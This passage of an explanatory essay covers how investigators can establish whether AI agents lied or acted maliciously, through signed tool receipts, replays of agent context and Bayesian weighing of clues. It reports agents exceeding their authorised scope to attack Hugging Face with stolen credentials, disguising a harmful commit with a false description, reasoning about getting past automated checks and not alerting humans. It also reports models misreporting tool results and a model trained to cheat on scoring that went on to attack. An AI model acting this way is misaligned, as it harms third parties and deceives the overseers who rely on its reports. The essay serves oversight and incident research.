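1. The model requests a tool call, and the harness runs it.
2. The harness computes a hash of the arguments and another of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
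3. The harness signs the two hashes, together with the receipt's number, the tool's name and the time.
4. It stores the receipt and gives the model the output and the receipt's number.
5. The model writes its answer and labels each claim with the receipt that supports it. Software then compares the claims with the receipts.

The signature is

$$s = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{number},\ \text{tool},\ H(x),\ H(y),\ t)$$

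where $x$ stands for the arguments, $y$ for the output, $t$ for the time and $H$ for the hash. HMAC is a standard function that combines data with a secret key $K$. The model never sees the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never ran. If it cites a receipt that doesn't exist, or says that a search found five emails when the receipt records three, the software flags the claim.

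Basu writes that changing the recorded number of results would also invalidate the signature, but the printed formula leaves that number out. An investigator would therefore have to recount the results in the raw output. The operator needs to keep that output as well, because nobody can reconstruct it from a hash.

To test NabaOS, Basu inserted errors into 1,200 correct answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish, and added 600 answers without errors. The system caught 91 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the clean answers. It did best on invented tool calls (94.2 per cent) and worst on web sources that the agent had never fetched (78.4 per cent). The six kinds of error were equally common and their separate rates average 87 per cent, so the overall figure of 91 per cent looks too high.

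Errors inserted by a researcher may be easier to catch than those models make themselves. Even a 4 per cent rate of false alarms can make most flags wrong when errors are rare. If one answer in 100 contained an error and the published rates held, only about one flag in five would be correct.

A receipt proves what the tool returned, but not that the model understood it. In the port example, it would preserve the line that the third agent misread. It would show the age of the second agent's reading, but not that a technician had since disabled the port. It would also certify the hostile email that an agent had made up and passed to a decoder, because the decoder did return that text. Basu acknowledges that the system can miss a misleading paraphrase and does not detect wrong data from a tool or faulty reasoning from correct data.

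Whoever runs the harness holds the signing key and could sign a false record, so an outsider who relies on the receipts still has to trust the operator. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of which controls on AI systems are technically feasible, similarly distinguishes a provider's confirmation that a record is intact from proof that a third party can check.

According to that study, providers already offer parts of such a system. Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so its servers can recognise them when a developer sends them back. Google's signatures for Gemini 3 also cover the model's requests to call functions. Amazon's Bedrock service keeps an audit log but does not sign each call. The Anthropic and Google signatures authenticate what the model wrote but would not prove what a tool on the developer's computer returned.

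### Running the agent again from the same point

Receipts provide little evidence about an agent's aims. To investigate them, researchers can restore the agent's context to the moment before it wrote the false report, change one thing, and let the model continue many times. If these runs differ from runs with the unchanged context, the behaviour depends on what the researchers changed.

One useful comparison is between

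$$P(\text{false report} \mid \text{result missing}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{false report} \mid \text{result present})$$

If supplying the result nearly eliminates the false reports, the model was probably filling a gap. A second comparison keeps the result in the context and changes the cost of honesty:

$$P(\text{false report} \mid \text{honesty costly}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{false report} \mid \text{honesty costless})$$

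For example, one version of the instructions might say that a failed test ends the project, and the other that an accurate report of failure earns full credit. The table uses invented numbers to show how three agents might behave in 100 continuations under each version.

| Condition | Agent A: false reports | Agent B: false reports | Agent C: false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result missing, honesty costless | 40 | 3 | 5 |
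| Result present, honesty costless | 2 | 2 | 38 |
| Result present, honesty costly | 3 | 45 | 39 |

Agent A invents results when it has none. Agent B reports accurately unless doing so would put it at a disadvantage, which suggests that it knowingly misreports. Agent C reports results incorrectly whenever it has them, whether or not accuracy would put it at a disadvantage, so it probably misreads the output. Agent B's figures don't establish malice, because wanting its work accepted would explain them.

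Anthropic used this method in its September investigation, but varied the evidence about the target instead of a tool's result. One such change was the notice that made Claude Opus 4.7 act against the real company much less often. A firmer prohibition in the user's message stopped the model in every replay. The model's conduct depended on whether it had permission and hardly at all on whether the company was real.

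The point at which a replay begins can affect the result. In replays of Mythos 5's run, Anthropic added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed it. A replay that starts late in an attack therefore partly measures the model's tendency to continue what it is already doing.

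*The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the moment at which a model commits to deception. Its researchers put models in situations where deception would be useful but was not requested, and sampled 50 continuations to estimate how likely deception was at different sentences in the reasoning. The likelihood often stayed level for a long stretch and then changed abruptly. But only 16.0 to 58.2 per cent of deceptive runs, depending on the model, had a clear turning point towards deception. An investigator may therefore find no single sentence at which the model "decided" to lie. The method also shows only when deception became likely, not why.

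Another approach is to vary what the recipient knows. A lie is useful only if the recipient doesn't already know the truth, so a model that tells the same falsehood to informed and uninformed recipients is probably not trying to mislead them. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested two families of openly available models in a guessing game and a stock-trading exercise. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the proposed deceptive mechanism. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer, which is direct evidence that the prospect of misleading the recipient influenced that preference.

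The same test would work for the case where Opus 4.6 reported 491 after a tool returned 492. Researchers could repeat the run with the tool's output visible to the user and check whether the false report became rarer.

When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, the model acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27 per cent of answers if the researchers described its reply as a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13 per cent otherwise. This suggests that the expected audience influenced its answers, though Anthropic does not consider the effect large.

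*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This weakens all such experiments. If researchers write that honesty will end the project, the model may lie because it takes the text as the start of a story about a lying machine. Researchers could test that explanation more easily if they worded each condition in several different ways.

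### Combining the evidence

An investigator can also use Bayes' rule to combine several weak clues about malice. The likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence $E$ is

$$L = \frac{P(E \mid \text{malicious act})}{P(E \mid \text{no malicious act})}$$

and the investigator multiplies the prior odds of malice by each ratio in turn. Suppose that one in 1,000 incidents of some kind is malicious, so that the prior odds are 1 to 999. The other numbers in this example are also invented.

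| Evidence | Share of malicious incidents with it (%) | Share of other incidents with it (%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | 60 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Benefit to the agent | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| Concealment | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Stated hostile aim | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |

If an investigator finds the first three, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 1.2 \times 2 \times 20 = \frac{48}{999}$$

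The probability of malice is then 48/1,047, or about 4.6 per cent. The agent gave a false report, benefited from it and apparently concealed something, yet an innocent explanation is still about 20 times as likely as malice. A stated hostile aim multiplies the odds of malice by another 100, to 4,800 to 999, which raises the probability to about 83 per cent.

The prior probability of malice matters as much as the evidence. If one incident in 100 were malicious, the first three pieces of evidence would give about a 33 per cent probability of malice instead of 4.6 per cent. Nobody has a reliable figure for this prior, so the calculation is better for comparing pieces of evidence than for deciding whether an incident was malicious.

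It also assumes that the clues are independent among malicious incidents and among innocent ones. Within each group, for instance, concealment must be no more common when the agent benefited than when it didn't. Real evidence often violates this assumption. Suppose the only sign of concealment is a deleted file, and the investigator finds the deletion suspicious only because of a sentence stating the agent's hostile aim. The deletion then adds no evidence beyond that sentence, and removing its factor of 20 lowers the probability from 83 to about 19 per cent.

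### Agents that knew they were out of scope

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

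Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains unusually direct evidence of what the agents knew. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part.

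When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to access the real company's system it had attacked, the model answered yes 75 per cent of the time. It acknowledged that it had no permission only after Anthropic then asked who had granted it.

The OpenAI agents' aim was also fairly clear. METR had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring program or access to it. They wrongly believed that the program would check how they had obtained their answers and wanted to fool it. They had been told that only the specified weakness counted.

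The attack therefore meets the definition of a malicious act used here, since the agents knowingly harmed another company for an aim their operators would reject. It did not require hostility towards Hugging Face. The motive was much the same as in a knowing misreport, to get a passing score for work they had not done properly, but here the agents broke into a company's systems to get it.

One episode meets all three tests for a deliberate falsehood. Using stolen credentials, an agent submitted a harmful change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The description was false, the agent knew what the change was for, and the harmless-sounding wording made the change less likely to attract attention.

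METR found only rare and weak reasoning by the agents about avoiding detection by people. The agents reasoned much more often about getting past automated checks. In the three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, it did not do so.

METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main message board between 7 and 13 July. It also reports that most transcripts are missing a small part of the agent's activity, that an unknown number end too early, and that agents had altered parts of some.

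The researchers could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One of these AI readers missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described the disguised change to the repository without making clear that it was malicious. When the researchers asked for a second review, another reader suggested that the first review might have overstated the problem.

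GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR did not catch the model lying about the transcripts, but it could not rule out lying and was not confident that it would have noticed.

These limits weaken METR's counts more than its quotations. An agent's written statement that it lacked permission is good evidence about that agent, even if an AI reader miscounted the others. METR found little reasoning about deceiving people, but that finding is less secure because unreliable AI readers could have missed some. METR also could not test its conclusions by re-running the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. As a result, nobody could check whether a clear prohibition would have stopped the model.

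### Is intent the right question?

Some of the difficulty may come from applying a human idea to a system it doesn't fit. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes that a change in context can easily alter what a model seems to believe, which makes it harder to attribute beliefs to a model than to a person or an animal. Shkolnikov argues that even evidence of a deceptive mechanism would not establish the model's agency in the deception, because the objective might have come from its training or the prompt.

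Intent also matters little to the people harmed. Hugging Face had to secure its systems whether the agents erred or acted maliciously. An operator should cut off a dangerous agent and notify the victims before establishing why it acted.

The best way to prevent another incident depends on what caused the first. A stop sequence can keep a model from writing a tool's result before the tool has run, but it can't keep a model from misreporting a result it has received. Opus 4.7 responded to a clear statement that it lacked permission, so better instructions would probably have helped. The internal research model usually gave up when it had a proper way to end an impossible task. Mythos 5 often carried on despite strong hints that its target was real, so more hints are a poor safeguard for a model like that.

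Some causes lie in training. Anthropic tested nine models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Eight were production models, and none of them attacked. The ninth was a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating on the scoring, and it attacked in 38 per cent of runs. If cheating learned in training spreads to attacks of this kind, developers need to repair the training tasks, because a clearer prompt would not remove the cause.

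These remedies depend on what makes the behaviour more or less likely, which researchers can test without a theory of machine consciousness. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* accepts that it is often useful to describe a model as if it had beliefs and goals. In this limited sense, "the agent lied to get its work accepted" is a prediction that false reports will become rarer when the agent is not penalised for honestly reporting failure.

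Many operators cannot test such a prediction, because they have one damaged record and no access to the original model. They can still choose a safeguard that works for several causes. For example, separate software that the agent cannot alter can test port 12 before anyone accepts the report. This test will catch a false "up" whether the agent guessed, misread the output or lied.
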